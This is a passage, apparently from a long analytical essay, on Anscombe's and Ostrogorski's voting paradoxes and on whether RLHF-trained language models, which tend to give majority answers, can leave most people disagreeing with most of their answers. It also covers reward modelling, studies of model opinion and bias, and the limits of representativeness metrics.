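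*a* × *d* ≤ 1 − M.

In the five-person example, three-fifths of the people disagree with the profile on two-thirds of the issues, so *a* × *d* is 0.4. M is 0.6, so 1 − M is also 0.4. The two sides are equal because Persons 4 and 5 agree with the profile on every issue. In Ana's group M is also 0.6, but only Eva disagrees with most of the profile, so *a* × *d* is 0.2.

With an odd number of issues, Anscombe's paradox requires more than half the people to disagree with the majority on more than half the issues. Then *a* × *d* is more than a quarter, so M must be less than three-quarters. So if M is at least three-quarters, Anscombe's paradox can't occur. This is the *rule of three-fourths*, which Wagner published in 1983.

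The rule still holds when some people tie, disagreeing with the majority profile on exactly half the issues. If the profile has fewer supporters than opponents, its supporters make up less than half the population. Everyone else disagrees with it on at least half the issues, so *a* × *d* is still more than a quarter.

Wagner's sequel, *Avoiding Anscombe's paradox*, replaces the two halves with any fractions α and β. If M is at least 1 − αβ, at most a share β of the people can disagree with the outcomes on more than a share α of the issues. This follows from the same inequality, because otherwise *a* × *d* would exceed αβ. If M is 0.9, for instance, at most 20% of people can disagree on more than half the issues, and at most 40% can disagree on more than a quarter of them. If M is 0.6, as many as 80% might disagree on more than half.

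The argument works for any list of answers, not just the majority's, with the fraction of matching answers in place of M. Wagner likewise stated his rule for any method of reaching decisions. The argument therefore covers a model that sometimes misses the majority view. If such a model's answers match three-quarters of the population's individual answers, most people can't disagree with most of its answers.

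Constantinescu and Wattenhofer suggest that the rule is one reason why some constitutional amendments need a three-fourths majority. This seems doubtful, because a high threshold can lower the average share of people who get what they voted for. When an amendment fails with 70% in favour, only the other 30% get what they voted for.

The figure of three-fourths can't be reduced by much. Suppose 101 people answer 51 issues, and 50 of them say Yes to everything. With the issues arranged in a circle, each of the other 51 people starts at a different issue, says No to 26 in a row, and says Yes to the remaining 25. Yes then wins every issue by 75 to 26, just under three-fourths of the vote, but 51 of the 101 people each disagree with the majority on 26 of the 51 issues.

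M can also be far below three-fourths without any paradox, as in Ana's group, so meeting the rule is sufficient but not necessary to avoid one. Many lists of contested questions will probably not meet it, since Wu, Chen and colleagues often found no answer with more than 60% support.

### The extremes

In the population with votes of 75 to 26, the unhappy majority disagrees with barely more than half of the answers. When votes are closer, the unhappy majority can disagree with many more. Constantinescu and Wattenhofer describe a family of populations that extends the five-person example to any number of issues. With 51 issues and 101 people, 50 people say Yes to everything, and the other 51 each say Yes to a different issue and No to the remaining 50.

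Every issue passes by 51 votes to 50. Yet 51 people, a majority, disagree with the majority profile on 50 of the 51 issues, or 98%. With more people and more issues, the figure can get as close to 100% as we like. It can't reach 100%, because if more than half the people disagreed with the profile on every issue, more than half of all answers would differ from the profile, and it would not be the majority's.

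We can also ask how many people could be unhappy, if disagreeing with just over half the answers is enough to count. Let *t* be an odd number of issues. Disagreeing on more than half of them means disagreeing on at least (*t* + 1)/2, so *d* is at least (*t* + 1)/2*t*. At most half of all answers can be mismatches, so *a* × *d* is at most 1/2. It follows that

*a* ≤ *t*/(*t* + 1).

The share of people who disagree with the majority on most issues is limited to 75% with three issues, 83% with five, and 98% with 51. A population can get very close to the three-issue limit. Suppose 26 of 101 people say Yes to all three issues, and the other 75 divide into three groups of 25, each of which says Yes to a different issue and No to the other two. Yes wins every vote by 51 to 50, and 75 people (74%) disagree with the majority on two of the three issues.

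The two extremes can't both occur, because *a* × *d* can't exceed one half. If nearly everyone disagrees with most of the answers, they disagree with only slightly more than half of them on average. A majority that disagrees with nearly all the answers can be only slightly more than half the population. For example, 60% of people could disagree with an average of up to 83% of the answers.

Both paradoxes also require a minimum number of issues and people. Neither can occur with only two issues, as *On the Probability of the Ostrogorski Paradox* points out for the strict version. To oppose a pair of answers, a person must disagree with both. If more people disagreed with both than agreed with both, there would be more mismatches than matches overall, so at least one of the answers would not be the majority's. The paradoxes also require at least five people, unless an issue is tied. Mbih and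 Valeu, who count a tied motion as rejected, find that four people are enough. Constantinescu and Wattenhofer report a result by Deb and Kelsey that Anscombe's paradox is always possible unless there are few voters or few issues.

### Other conditions that rule the paradoxes out

Ostrogorski's paradox in its broad form, where the majority profile loses a package vote to some rival, can occur even when the average majority is three-fourths. In the five-issue example, the average majority M was 0.76, but the two unanimous issues raised it without affecting the package vote.

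Baharav and colleagues show that a majority of at least three-fourths on *every* issue does rule it out. Whichever issues a rival changes, the average majority on those issues is then at least three-fourths, so Anscombe's paradox can't occur on them. And the rival can win only if it does. (Versions of both rules also exist for issues of unequal weight.)

Laffond and Lainé look instead at how often any two people disagree. In a large population, Anscombe's paradox can't occur if every pair of people disagrees on less than √2 − 1, or about 41.4%, of the issues. If no two people disagree on more than 31.25% of the issues, fewer than 20% of people can disagree with most of the majority's answers.

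The proof of the exact figure is long, but Laffond and Lainé also prove a simpler limit of one-third. Let *r* be the largest share of issues on which any two people differ. If we took one person's answers as the group's profile, that person would have no disagreement with it and nobody else would disagree on more than a share *r* of the issues, so the average disagreement would be below *r*. The majority profile has no more total mismatches than that person's profile, so the average disagreement with it is also below *r*. Now suppose the paradox occurs. More than half the people disagree with the majority profile on over half the issues. Everyone else differs from these people on at most a share *r* of the issues, and so disagrees with the majority profile on more than 1/2 − *r*. The average disagreement is then more than 1/2 − *r*/2. Since it is also below *r*, *r* must be more than one-third.

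Few real populations will meet either limit, since one pair of people with very different views is enough to break it. Even typical pairs may disagree too often. If an issue splits 60 to 40, two people chosen at random disagree about it 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). If every issue had the same split, it would have to be about 71 to 29 or more lopsided for the average pair to differ on no more than 41.4% of issues.

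The limit also allows few different profiles. With five issues, no two people may differ on more than two, so at most six of the 32 possible profiles can be present. Laffond and Lainé give the maximum as five, but any profile together with the five that differ from it by one answer meets the limit.

### Opinions that switch once

Under the last safe condition, two people can disagree on every issue, as long as everyone's answers follow a pattern. Suppose the three issues are whether the state should own the railways, the water companies and the supermarkets. Some people would nationalise nothing (profile No, No, No), some only the railways (Yes, No, No), some the railways and water (Yes, Yes, No), and some all three (Yes, Yes, Yes).

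The majority profile is a Condorcet winner however many people hold each of these views. If an odd number of people are lined up from least to most keen on state ownership, the person in the middle has the majority's answers. Everyone keener than her shares all her Yeses, and everyone less keen shares all her Noes. Any rival profile reverses some of her answers. If it reverses more Yeses than Noes, the keener people all vote against it, and together with her they are a majority. If it reverses more Noes than Yeses, the less keen people all vote against it, and they too form a majority with her. If it reverses equally many of each, nobody on either side prefers the rival, and she votes against it.

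This is a simple case of *single-switch* opinions. In general, opinions are single-switch if we can reword some of the issues and order them all so that nobody's answers change more than once along the list. The order above also allows No, No, Yes and No, Yes, Yes, so someone could want to nationalise only the supermarkets. It excludes only Yes, No, Yes and No, Yes, No. Laffond and Lainé proved in *Single-switch preferences and the Ostrogorski paradox* that this condition rules out both paradoxes, and Baharav and colleagues later gave a shorter proof.

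The five-person example does not meet the single-switch condition. Three issues allow eight profiles, which form four pairs of opposites. Single-switch opinions can include profiles from only three of those pairs, however the issues are ordered and worded, but the five people's profiles come from all four. If nobody held Person 3's view, the remaining opinions would be single-switch, and neither paradox could occur, however many people held each one.

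Baharav and colleagues show that a computer can check the condition in time proportional to the size of the table. If the condition fails, a small piece of the table always proves it, with either three people and four issues or four people and three issues. They also explain that this is the most general condition of its kind, because if a population's opinions aren't single-switch, Ostrogorski's paradox would occur for some other numbers of people holding the same sets of opinions or their opposites.

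Few surveys are likely to meet the single-switch condition. With *t* issues, it allows only 2*t* profiles of opinion, which for ten issues is 20 of the 1,024 possible. A thousand respondents would all have to have one of those 20 profiles, even if every question concerned the same left–right divide. The condition explains why neatly ordered opinions are safe from paradox, but it probably won't show that an actual list of contested questions is safe too.

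### Checking a particular population

A population that meets none of these conditions may still be free of paradox. If we have everyone's answers, we can easily check for Anscombe's paradox by comparing each person with the majority profile. The broad Ostrogorski paradox is much harder to check for, because any of a huge number of rival profiles might beat the majority profile.

Baharav and colleagues prove that deciding whether a population has a Condorcet winner is *co-NP-hard*, even if all issues count equally and the number of people is odd. This means that the problem is at least as hard as every problem in co-NP, the class of problems in which a computer can quickly check a proof that the answer is No. Nobody knows a method that solves co-NP-hard problems quickly in every case. We can show that the majority profile is not a Condorcet winner by naming one rival and counting the votes,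 but to show that it is one, we may have to eliminate every rival.

The proof uses a population much like the five-person example. Suppose we have *n* people, each issue gets a Yes from at least one of them, and we want to know whether some profile suits all of them better than Yes on everything. Computer scientists already knew that this problem is NP-hard. Now add *n* − 1 people who say Yes to everything. The majority now says Yes on every issue, and all the new people will vote for the majority profile against any rival, so a rival can win only if all *n* of the original people prefer it. A quick method for finding out whether the majority profile can lose would therefore also solve the original problem quickly.

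This hardness matters in practice only for long lists of issues. A computer can try every rival when there are 20 issues, but the 48 issues in Barmettler's set of Swiss referenda would give about 281 trillion rivals, and 100 issues would give far too many for any computer to try. The result concerns the worst case, and many particular populations may be easier. A developer could start with rivals that change only three of the majority's answers, of which there are 17,296 for 48 issues. If one of them wins, the paradox occurs, but if none does, a rival that changes more answers might still win.

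Baharav and colleagues see this as an advantage, because opponents of the majority profile will struggle to find the rival that defeats it, so nobody needs to fear that they will call a vote. That might reassure a committee chair, but it is less reassuring if the question is whether people would prefer another set of answers, since they could prefer one that nobody has found.

### Which patterns of opinion produce the paradox

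Polarised opinion does not by itself cause Anscombe's paradox. If 51% of a population hold one profile and 49% hold its opposite, every issue is almost tied and M is only 0.51. But the majority profile is the larger camp's profile, so 51% of people agree with all of it.

Opinions that vary independently are also safe if the population is large and each issue has a clear majority. Suppose 58% of people say Yes to each of eleven issues, and knowing a person's answer to one doesn't help us predict her answers to the others. The average person agrees with the majority on 58% of the issues. Some people agree on fewer by chance, but only about 29% disagree with the majority on six or more, and this share shrinks as we add issues.

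The dangerous pattern combines the two. Suppose 40% of the population is a bloc that says Yes to everything, and the other 60% are scattered, each with a 30% chance of saying Yes to any given issue. Yes again gets 58% on every issue, with 40% from the bloc and 18% from the rest. But this time about 92% of the scattered people, or about 55% of the population, disagree with most of the majority's answers, so the paradox occurs.

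The scattered people lose because they rarely say No together. On each issue the bloc needs only a sixth of them to form a majority, and it gets nearly a third, a different third each time. A smaller bloc can do the same if the others are more evenly divided. With many issues, a bloc of 20% would be enough if a random 40% of the others said Yes on each issue. Yes would then win every vote with 52%, and almost all of the other 80% would disagree with most of the results.

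An equally large bloc on the other side would prevent the paradox. If two such blocs always give opposite answers, their votes cancel and everyone else decides each issue. With an odd number of issues, one of the blocs must agree with most of the results. If the remaining people's opinions vary independently, at least half of them will also agree with most of the results, apart from chance variation in small groups. So the paradox requires one side to be more united than the other, as when a disciplined party faces opponents who agree with one another on little.

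### How often random populations show the paradox

Estimates of how often the paradoxes occur depend on an assumption about how opinions arise. Kelly used the simplest, known as *impartial culture*, in which every person answers every issue by tossing a fair coin. For each combination of 3, 5 or 7 issues and an odd number of people from 5 to 21, he drew 100,000 random tables and counted those in which the majority profile lost to its opposite. Bezembinder and Van Acker's *The ostrogorski paradox and its relation to nontransitive choice* (1985) had already presented a different approach to simulating the problem.

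Kelly estimated that Anscombe's paradox occurs in 1.50% of tables with five people and three issues. We can calculate the exact figure because the five-person example is the only possible pattern. There are 10 ways to choose which three people are unhappy, 6 ways to match them with issues and 8 ways to word the issues. That makes 480 tables out of 32,768, or 1.46%, so Kelly's estimate was slightly high but within sampling error.

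The frequency rose with the number of people and fell with the number of issues. With 21 people it was 3.55% for three issues, 1.51% for five and 0.65% for seven. Kelly conjectured that both trends continue, and that the frequency falls to zero as the number of issues grows.

Mbih and Valeu assume an *impartial anonymous culture*, in which every possible tally of how many people hold each profile is equally likely. This produces much more varied populations than coin tosses do. With three issues there are eight profiles, and in a large coin-tossing population nearly an eighth of the people hold each one, whereas a random tally may give one profile most of the population. Mbih and Valeu derived exact formulas for three issues, and the frequency of Anscombe's paradox approaches 1 in 32, or 3.125%, as the population grows. For more issues they relied mainly on simulation.

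| Number of issues | Kelly: coin tosses, 21 people | Mbih and Valeu: random tallies, 99 people |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.55% | 3.125% (limit for large populations) |
| 5 | 1.51% | 1.80% |
| 7 | 0.65% | 0.79% |
| 9 | – | 0.35% |
| 11 | – | 0.16% |

The two columns are surprisingly similar given how different the assumptions are. The paradox can be much rarer when the number of issues is even. With four issues and 99 people, Mbih and Valeu found it in only about 0.001% of cases, largely because of how they define it. They require more than half of all the people to disagree with at least three of the four answers, and many people will agree with exactly two. If we counted those people as abstaining, as Baharav and colleagues do, the paradox would presumably be more common.

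Mbih and Valeu also give a much higher figure, 17.19%, for what they call Ostrogorski's paradox with three issues. This figure is for the effect that Nurmi takes from Bezembinder and Van Acker, not the chance that the majority profile loses a package vote. Because Mbih and Valeu define the paradox differently from Kelly, they complain that he really measured Anscombe's paradox. He did, but the two paradoxes are identical under his definition.

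*On the Probability of the Ostrogorski Paradox*, a 2021 chapter by William Gehrlein and Vincent Merlin, allows for voters who tend to follow party lines. For three issues and a large electorate, the probability of the strict paradox stays below 2% however strong that tendency is. For four issues it is almost zero, even under an assumption that exaggerates it. Gehrlein and Merlin conclude that the paradox is unlikely to be seen in a real vote with a large electorate. Their figure may be lower than Kelly's partly because, if the two parties' positions are fixed in advance, the strict paradox can occur only when the majority sides with one party on all three issues. Only 0.78% of Mbih and Valeu's random tallies meet that requirement and also show Anscombe's paradox, a quarter of the share that show Anscombe's paradox overall.

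These estimates are evidence that Anscombe's paradox needs an unusual arrangement of opinions, but they are weaker evidence about how likely it is in any particular population. Gehrlein and Lepelley (2010), in *The Value of Research Based on Simple Assumptions about Voters' Preferences*, defend the use of such models but acknowledge that they are often criticised. Modelling opinions as coin tosses makes the paradox too likely by producing nearly tied votes on every issue, but also too unlikely by producing no united blocs. Letting voters follow two parties adds blocs, but these may mostly be opposing camps, which don't produce the paradox, rather than one bloc facing voters who disagree among themselves.

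Election results rarely include enough detail to check for the paradox, and it did not appear in Drutman's bundles of American policy questions. If a population's individual answers are on record, counting the people who disagree with the majority profile would be better than relying on any of these percentages.

The decline with more issues also applies only to Anscombe's paradox and the strict Ostrogorski paradox. The broad paradox can only become more likely as issues are added, since a rival that already beats the majority profile can copy the profile's answer to the new issue and still win. Ten issues contain 120 sets of three, and with 21 people answering by coin toss, each set has about a 3.55% chance of showing Anscombe's paradox. On average, about four of the 120 sets will show it, and one is enough for the majority profile to lose a package vote. This suggests that on closely divided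 issues the broad paradox could be common even when hardly any population shows Anscombe's paradox on the full list. The average doesn't give the exact probability of the broad paradox, because the sets overlap and a few populations may contain many sets that show Anscombe's paradox.

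## Do language models give the majority's answer on every issue?

Developers train language models on people's judgements of individual replies, and do not usually poll a population on a list of issues to find the majority answers for a model to give. When a prompt has two possible answers, this training favours the one that most of the people judging prefer. The model may still give a different answer from most of the public on many issues, because its answers also depend on who judged the replies and on what it tended to say before this training.

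### How reward learning favours the majority

Developers usually turn a text-predicting model into an assistant by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Annotators see two replies to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. The developer uses these choices to fit a *reward model*, which gives every reply a score, and then trains the language model to produce high-scoring replies. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys what this procedure does when annotators disagree. Because each reply gets only one score, fitting the scores settles the disagreement much as a vote would.

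Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula. If replies A and B have scores *r*_A and *r*_B, the predicted share of annotators who prefer A is

1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)).

Suppose 60% of annotators prefer Yes to No. The formula fits this exactly if Yes scores ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, higher than No. If only 40% preferred Yes, it would score about 0.41 lower than No. With two candidate replies, the one most annotators prefer always gets the higher score.

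This calculation uses only the split on that one prompt. Five annotators with the opinions of Farid, Grace, Hana, Ivan and Julia would give Yes a lead of 0.41 on each of the three questions. The scores don't record that Farid, Grace and Hana are each in the minority on two of those questions.

Many developers go further, according to Halpern and colleagues, and replace the annotators' individual choices with the majority's label, so a 51% majority and a 99% majority produce the same result. This may be justified if disagreement is mostly error. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, note that raters disagree 37% of the time in one widely used dataset, and that much of this variation is probably random noise. A majority vote filters out careless clicks, but it also filters out deliberate minority choices, such as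 those of people who oppose compulsory voting.

### More than two replies

With three or more candidate replies, the highest-scoring reply can be one that most annotators like less than another candidate. Halpern and colleagues show that, under ideal conditions, the scores rank replies by *Borda score*, the chance that a random annotator prefers the reply to a randomly drawn candidate.

Suppose that, on the question about car-free streets, 55% of annotators now rank broad expansion first, expansion with exemptions second and no change last. The other 45% rank expansion with exemptions first, no change second and broad expansion last.

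| Reply | Preferred to broad expansion | Preferred to exemptions | Preferred to no change | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad expansion | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Exemptions | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| No change | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

Exemptions get the highest score, although 55% of annotators prefer broad expansion to either alternative. Halpern and colleagues describe this as favouring a broadly acceptable reply over one with a narrower majority behind it. If the developer first replaces the annotators' choices with majority labels, broad expansion comes first instead, because it wins both of its comparisons. The labels lead to the *Copeland rule*, which ranks replies by how many comparisons they win by majority.

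The winner can also depend on which replies the developer compares. If "no change" were removed from the table, broad expansion would beat exemptions by 55% to 45% under either method. In practice, a language model writes the replies, and it may word one answer in many ways and another in only a few. Halpern and colleagues report that standard reward learning is sensitive to such near-duplicates.

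### The pull of the starting model

In the last stage of training, the developer rewards the language model for high-scoring replies but penalises it for moving too far from the model it started as. Slocum and colleagues work out where this leads when a share *p* of annotators prefer Yes to No and training succeeds perfectly:

final odds of Yes = starting odds of Yes × (*p* / (1 − *p*))^(1/β).

Here β is the strength of the penalty, which developers typically set between 0.01 and 0.1. A β of 0.1 raises the ratio of supporters to opponents to the tenth power. If 80% prefer Yes and the starting model was equally likely to answer Yes or No, the final odds of a Yes are about a million to one. Even a 60% majority gives odds of about 58 to one, so the model would answer Yes 98% of the time. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out that with no penalty, the model would always give the answer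 with the highest reward.

This is close to the majority-taking rule, but the starting model's odds can outweigh the majority. Suppose β is 0.1. If the starting model answered No 99% of the time, it would still answer No about 63% of the time after a 60% majority for Yes. A 52% majority multiplies the odds of Yes by only 2.2, so a model that started out answering No more than 69% of the time would still mostly answer No. When β is 0.01, the same majority multiplies the odds by about 3,000. The most severe cases of Anscombe's paradox need close votes, which are also the votes that the starting odds can most easily outweigh.

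*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the extreme case "preference collapse", in which a model that almost never gives one of the two answers before training almost never gives it afterward, whatever the annotators think. Experiments on two older models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, showed the effect.

These formulas also assume that training can adjust the score of each reply separately. Actual reward models compute every score from the same parameters, so a change that improves the score of one reply can worsen another. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem about a simplified reward model of this kind. For some populations, the model that best fits the data overall scores one reply below another even though every annotator prefers the first. Training can therefore also give the lower score to a reply that only 60% of annotators prefer.

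### Evidence that models settle on one answer

Wu and colleagues, who coined the term "majority-default collapse", tested four open-weight models with up to 15 billion parameters on GlobalOpinionQA. In the simplest condition, they told a model which country it was from and recorded the probability it gave to each answer. They compared this with their own method, which uses no survey answers for training. It uses public statistics to construct demographic groups, has a model write several different perspectives for each group, and averages the resulting answers.

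They measured the gap between model and public with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when the two divide their answers identically. Averaged over 28,763 question–country pairs, the distance was 0.32 to 0.42 for the simple prompt, depending on the model, and 0.27 to 0.29 for their method. Their method also beat an earlier one, Modular Pluralism, by 13% to 25%. Writing only one perspective per group made the results much worse, which suggests that people of the same age, sex and religion still disagree a good deal.

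For one model, Mistral-7B, most of the improvement came from the 56.8% of pairs in which no answer had more than 60% support. On these pairs, the simple prompt put too much probability on a single answer. (The share of such pairs is 46.3% with a cutoff of 55% and 66.0% with a cutoff of 65%.) On one question from Pakistan, where the leading answer had only 30% support, the distance was 0.169 for the simple prompt and 0.019 for the new method. Where one answer dominated, the methods gave similarly concentrated predictions.

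The distances don't tell us how often the single answer that a model favoured was the majority's.

Newer and larger models do the same. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) asked six models, including GPT-6-sol, to answer eight questions as each of 640 invented citizens. On a question about environmental priorities, just over two-thirds of the real population chose one answer, but four of the six models gave that answer for at least 90% of their citizens, exaggerating a real majority. Across all the questions, each model's figures were 23 to 31 percentage points away from the population's, and an error that large could turn a 60% majority into a minority. GPT-6-sol was no more accurate than the much older GPT-4.1-mini.

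Both studies asked models to play members of a population, so neither shows how a model answers when a user asks for its own view. It may then take no side. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, put 434 short controversial questions to versions of Llama 2, five times each. The version before alignment training mostly answered either Yes or No, while the trained chat version mostly presented both sides, and did so more consistently. This evidence is old and comes from a small model, but it points to a general gap in the theory. If annotators on both sides of a question prefer a balanced reply, reward learning will favour that reply, and the model's answer profile will have a blank for that question instead of the majority's answer.

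### Whose majority?

The annotators who choose between replies are a small and unusual group. According to *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026), *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar and colleagues, 2023) found an early sign of their influence, in that OpenAI's instruction-tuned models gave opinions closer to those of the demographic groups the annotators came from. Reviewing later work, Williams and colleagues report that models tend to match Western opinion better than opinion elsewhere, and left-leaning views better than others. In a similar summary, *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) reports that models trained by RLHF are closest to liberal, well-educated people with high incomes, and that most of 24 conversational models in one comparison answered left of centre.

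Recent measurements mostly agree that language models lean left. *PoliticsBench* (2026) tested eight models in twenty role-play scenarios and scored their replies on ten political traits. The models averaged 16.4 out of 20 on the liberal traits and 9.3 on the conservative ones, with egalitarianism near the top and deference to authority at the bottom. They resembled one another on every trait except moral certainty, where Grok scored much higher than Claude. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) found that the larger models in every family it tested gave more left-leaning and libertarian answers. If that pattern has continued, making models more capable will not by itself bring their answers closer to the public's majority view.

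A model with a political lean can still give the majority's answer. On the four American topics that Drutman bundled, the Democrats' position was more popular, so a model that always took the liberal side would have given the majority's answer on all four. It would miss the majority's answer only where most people take the conservative side. Models also may not take one side consistently. Williams and colleagues cite 2024 research that found that most models favour particular policies, but found too little evidence that they hold a consistent ideology across subjects.

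These measurements don't show how often a model sides with an actual majority. Barmettler's Swiss study does, and GPT-5.4's score was nearly perfect, much better than one would expect of a model with a strong lean. But referenda in one country are a narrow test, even if the model hadn't already seen the results. The study shows that a current model can come close to a majority profile, but it doesn't show that models generally do.

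Some models may not have a single set of answers to compare with the majority's. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) put politically charged factual questions to a Llama 3 and a Qwen3 model while varying the user's apparent identity. Both gave more liberal answers to women than to men, and more conservative answers to Black users than to White ones. To say whether models like these give the majority's answers, we would have to specify who is asking as well as which population's majority we mean.

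### Building majorities in on purpose

A developer could deliberately aim for the majority's answers. *Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) sets out a theory of how to do this when there are too many people and issues to ask everyone about everything. The developer samples person–issue pairs and records each person's answer to the issue in their pair. The developer then picks the answer profile that matches the most sampled answers, out of those the model can adopt. If the model can adopt any profile and the sample is large enough, this is the majority profile.

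Qiu proves that the chosen profile will probably match nearly as many of the whole population's answers as the best available profile. If every profile is possible, the sample must grow slightly faster than the number of issues. Halving the permitted error requires a sample roughly four times as large. If the model can't adopt some profiles, perhaps because earlier training links its answers to different issues, the best available profile may differ from the majority's on some issues. Qiu also shows that with three or more answers per issue, no method can satisfy several reasonable-looking conditions at once, so the guarantee for Yes-or-No questions is unusually favourable.

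The theory treats existing preference datasets as samples of this kind, which makes ordinary alignment training a rough version of the same method. The method maximises the fraction of matching answers, so it does nothing to avoid Anscombe's paradox.

*Nash learning from human feedback*, which Halpern and colleagues also cover, can have the same problem even though it compares whole models with each other. It uses no reward scores and aims for a model that no rival can beat, where one model beats another if a random annotator is more likely to prefer its reply to a random prompt. On Yes-or-No questions, and without a penalty for leaving the starting model, no rival can beat a model that always gives the majority's answer. In the earlier example with five people and five issues, the majority profile gets 60% support on the three issues where it differs from No, No, No, Yes, Yes, and ties on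 the other two. It wins with an average of 56%, even though three of the five people prefer the rival.

Another proposal is to let the public write a model's constitution, the list of principles that a developer uses to train it. Halpern and colleagues cite Collective Constitutional AI, a 2024 project to align a language model using public input, and remark that a constitution itself results from combining people's preferences. If the drafters put each proposed principle to a vote and kept those with a majority, their decisions would form the majority profile. Anscombe's paradox could then occur, with most people disagreeing with most of the decisions about what to include.

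Such a constitution still wouldn't guarantee that the model gives the majority's answer to a particular question. Most people might vote for both "respect individual choice" and "protect public health", but somebody would still have to decide what the model should say about compulsory vaccination. Halpern and colleagues argue more generally that resolving conflicts between principles requires discretion.

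### How much difference do the errors make?

The AI model in these paradoxes is an idealisation of how reward learning favours one of two answers. It requires that the majority of annotators prefer the same answer as the majority of the population, that the starting model's own leanings never outweigh that preference, and that the assistant always takes a side. Real models depart from each of these conditions, by amounts that vary from issue to issue.

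A model that gets the majority's answer wrong on one question can remove the problem or create it. In Farid's group, the majority profile has only two supporters. If a model wrongly answered No on the voting age, it would agree with Farid, Grace, Ivan and Julia on two questions out of three, and only Hana would disagree with most of its answers. In Ana's group, the majority profile has four supporters out of five. If a model wrongly answered Yes on compulsory voting, only Ana and Chloe would agree with most of its answers.

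For an actual model, we therefore need to compare its own answers with people's, whether or not they are the majority's.

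## Can the usual measures of representativeness detect the paradoxes?

Researchers usually compare a language model with a population by measuring the gap between their answers on each question and averaging the gaps. The average can show that a model is far from public opinion, but not whether Anscombe's paradox occurs, because it is calculated only from the totals for each question, and the paradox depends on how each person answered across all the questions.

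### The standard score

Suppose a survey has *t* questions. For question *q*, let *P*(*q*) be the way the population's answers divide, and *Q*(*q*) the way the model's answers divide if we ask it the question many times. The usual score is

score = 1 − (1/*t*) × Σ *d*(*Q*(*q*), *P*(*q*)),

where the sum runs over all the questions. The distance *d* is 0 if model and population divide identically and 1 if they are as different as possible.

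*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* uses a score of this form and calls it representativeness. It uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far we would have to move answers along the response scale to turn one distribution into the other. So if everybody in a population answers "a great deal", a model that always answers "a fair amount" scores better than one that always answers "not at all". Williams and colleagues use the same distance for questions with ordered answers and a different one for the rest. Wu, Chen and colleagues used another version of the same idea when they averaged Jensen–Shannon distances over thousands of questions.

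With only two possible answers, the Wasserstein distance is the difference between the population's share of Yes answers and the model's. If 60% of people say Yes and the model always says Yes, the distance is 0.4 and the model scores 0.6 on that question. If it always says No, it scores 0.4. For a model that gives one fixed answer to each question, the score is therefore the fraction of the population's answers that match the model's. For a model that takes every majority view, this fraction is the average majority, M.

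A distributional model that said Yes in 60% of its replies would get a perfect score of 1. The score therefore ranks it above the majority-taking model, even though the latter agrees with more people on each question. That ranking makes sense if the aim is to reproduce the spread of opinion, but a majority-taking model loses marks whenever people disagree, whether or not there is a paradox. Only a high score is informative about the paradox, since a fixed set of answers that scores at least 0.75 is safe by the rule of three-fourths.

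### Populations with the same totals

The *marginal distribution* of a question is the share of the population that gives each answer, regardless of how people answer other questions. The standard score uses no other information about the population. Comparing the five-person example with a population of two opposing camps shows what this leaves out.

| | Five-person example | Agreement share | Two camps | Agreement share |
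|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | Yes, No, No | 1/3 | Yes, Yes, Yes | 3/3 |
| Person 2 | No, Yes, No | 1/3 | Yes, Yes, Yes | 3/3 |
| Person 3 | No, No, Yes | 1/3 | Yes, Yes, Yes | 3/3 |
| Person 4 | Yes, Yes, Yes | 3/3 | No, No, No | 0/3 |
| Person 5 | Yes, Yes, Yes | 3/3 | No, No, No | 0/3 |
| **Yes on each issue** | 3 of 5 | | 3 of 5 | |
| **Mostly agree with Yes, Yes, Yes** | 2 of 5 | | 3 of 5 | |

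Every issue divides 3 to 2 for Yes in both populations, so their marginal distributions are identical. Any score we calculate from those distributions is therefore the same for both populations, whichever distance we choose and whatever answers the model gives. Yet most people in the first population disagree with most of the majority's answers, while most people in the second agree with all of them.

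The same totals are also consistent with a better result, as in Ana's group, where four of the five people mostly agree with the majority. With these totals, the number of people who mostly agree can only be two, three or four, because nine of the fifteen answers match the majority profile. Giving all five people two matches each would take ten, and if only one person had more than one match, there could be at most seven.

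In *The Sum of the Parts Can Violate the Whole* (2001), the mathematician Donald Saari and the political scientist Katri Sieberg compared votes on separate proposals with votes on a bundle. They traced the conflicts between the two to a loss of information. Separate votes record how many people support each proposal, but not which combination of proposals each person supports. They therefore worked backwards from the totals to all the populations that could have produced them, and asked how likely the various possibilities were.

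We can do the same for five people and three issues. There are 10 ways to choose which three people say Yes to an issue, so 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 different tables of answers give a 3 to 2 vote for Yes on every issue.

| People who mostly agree with the majority | Number of tables |
|---|---|
| 2 (Anscombe's paradox) | 60 |
| 3 | 640 |
| 4 | 300 |

If every table were equally likely, the chance of the paradox would be 6%. But a developer who has only the totals can't tell which of the 1,000 tables describes the actual users.

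### Averaging over individuals, and over groups

Comparing a model's answers with individuals' answers doesn't reveal the paradox if we average the matches in the wrong order. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026) describes a common measure called individual accuracy, which counts, question by question, how often a model's answer matches that of the person it is imitating. By this count, a model that says Yes to everything gets nine of fifteen answers right in the five-person example, in the two camps and in Ana's group. To find the paradox, we have to add up each person's matches first, then count how many people match the model on more than half the questions.

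Scoring each demographic group separately may help. Wu and Bodhwani give a hypothetical case in which 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large group prefer option A, while a model reverses the two figures. The model matches the whole population perfectly, at 50% for each option, but is badly wrong about both groups. Separate scores would show this error.

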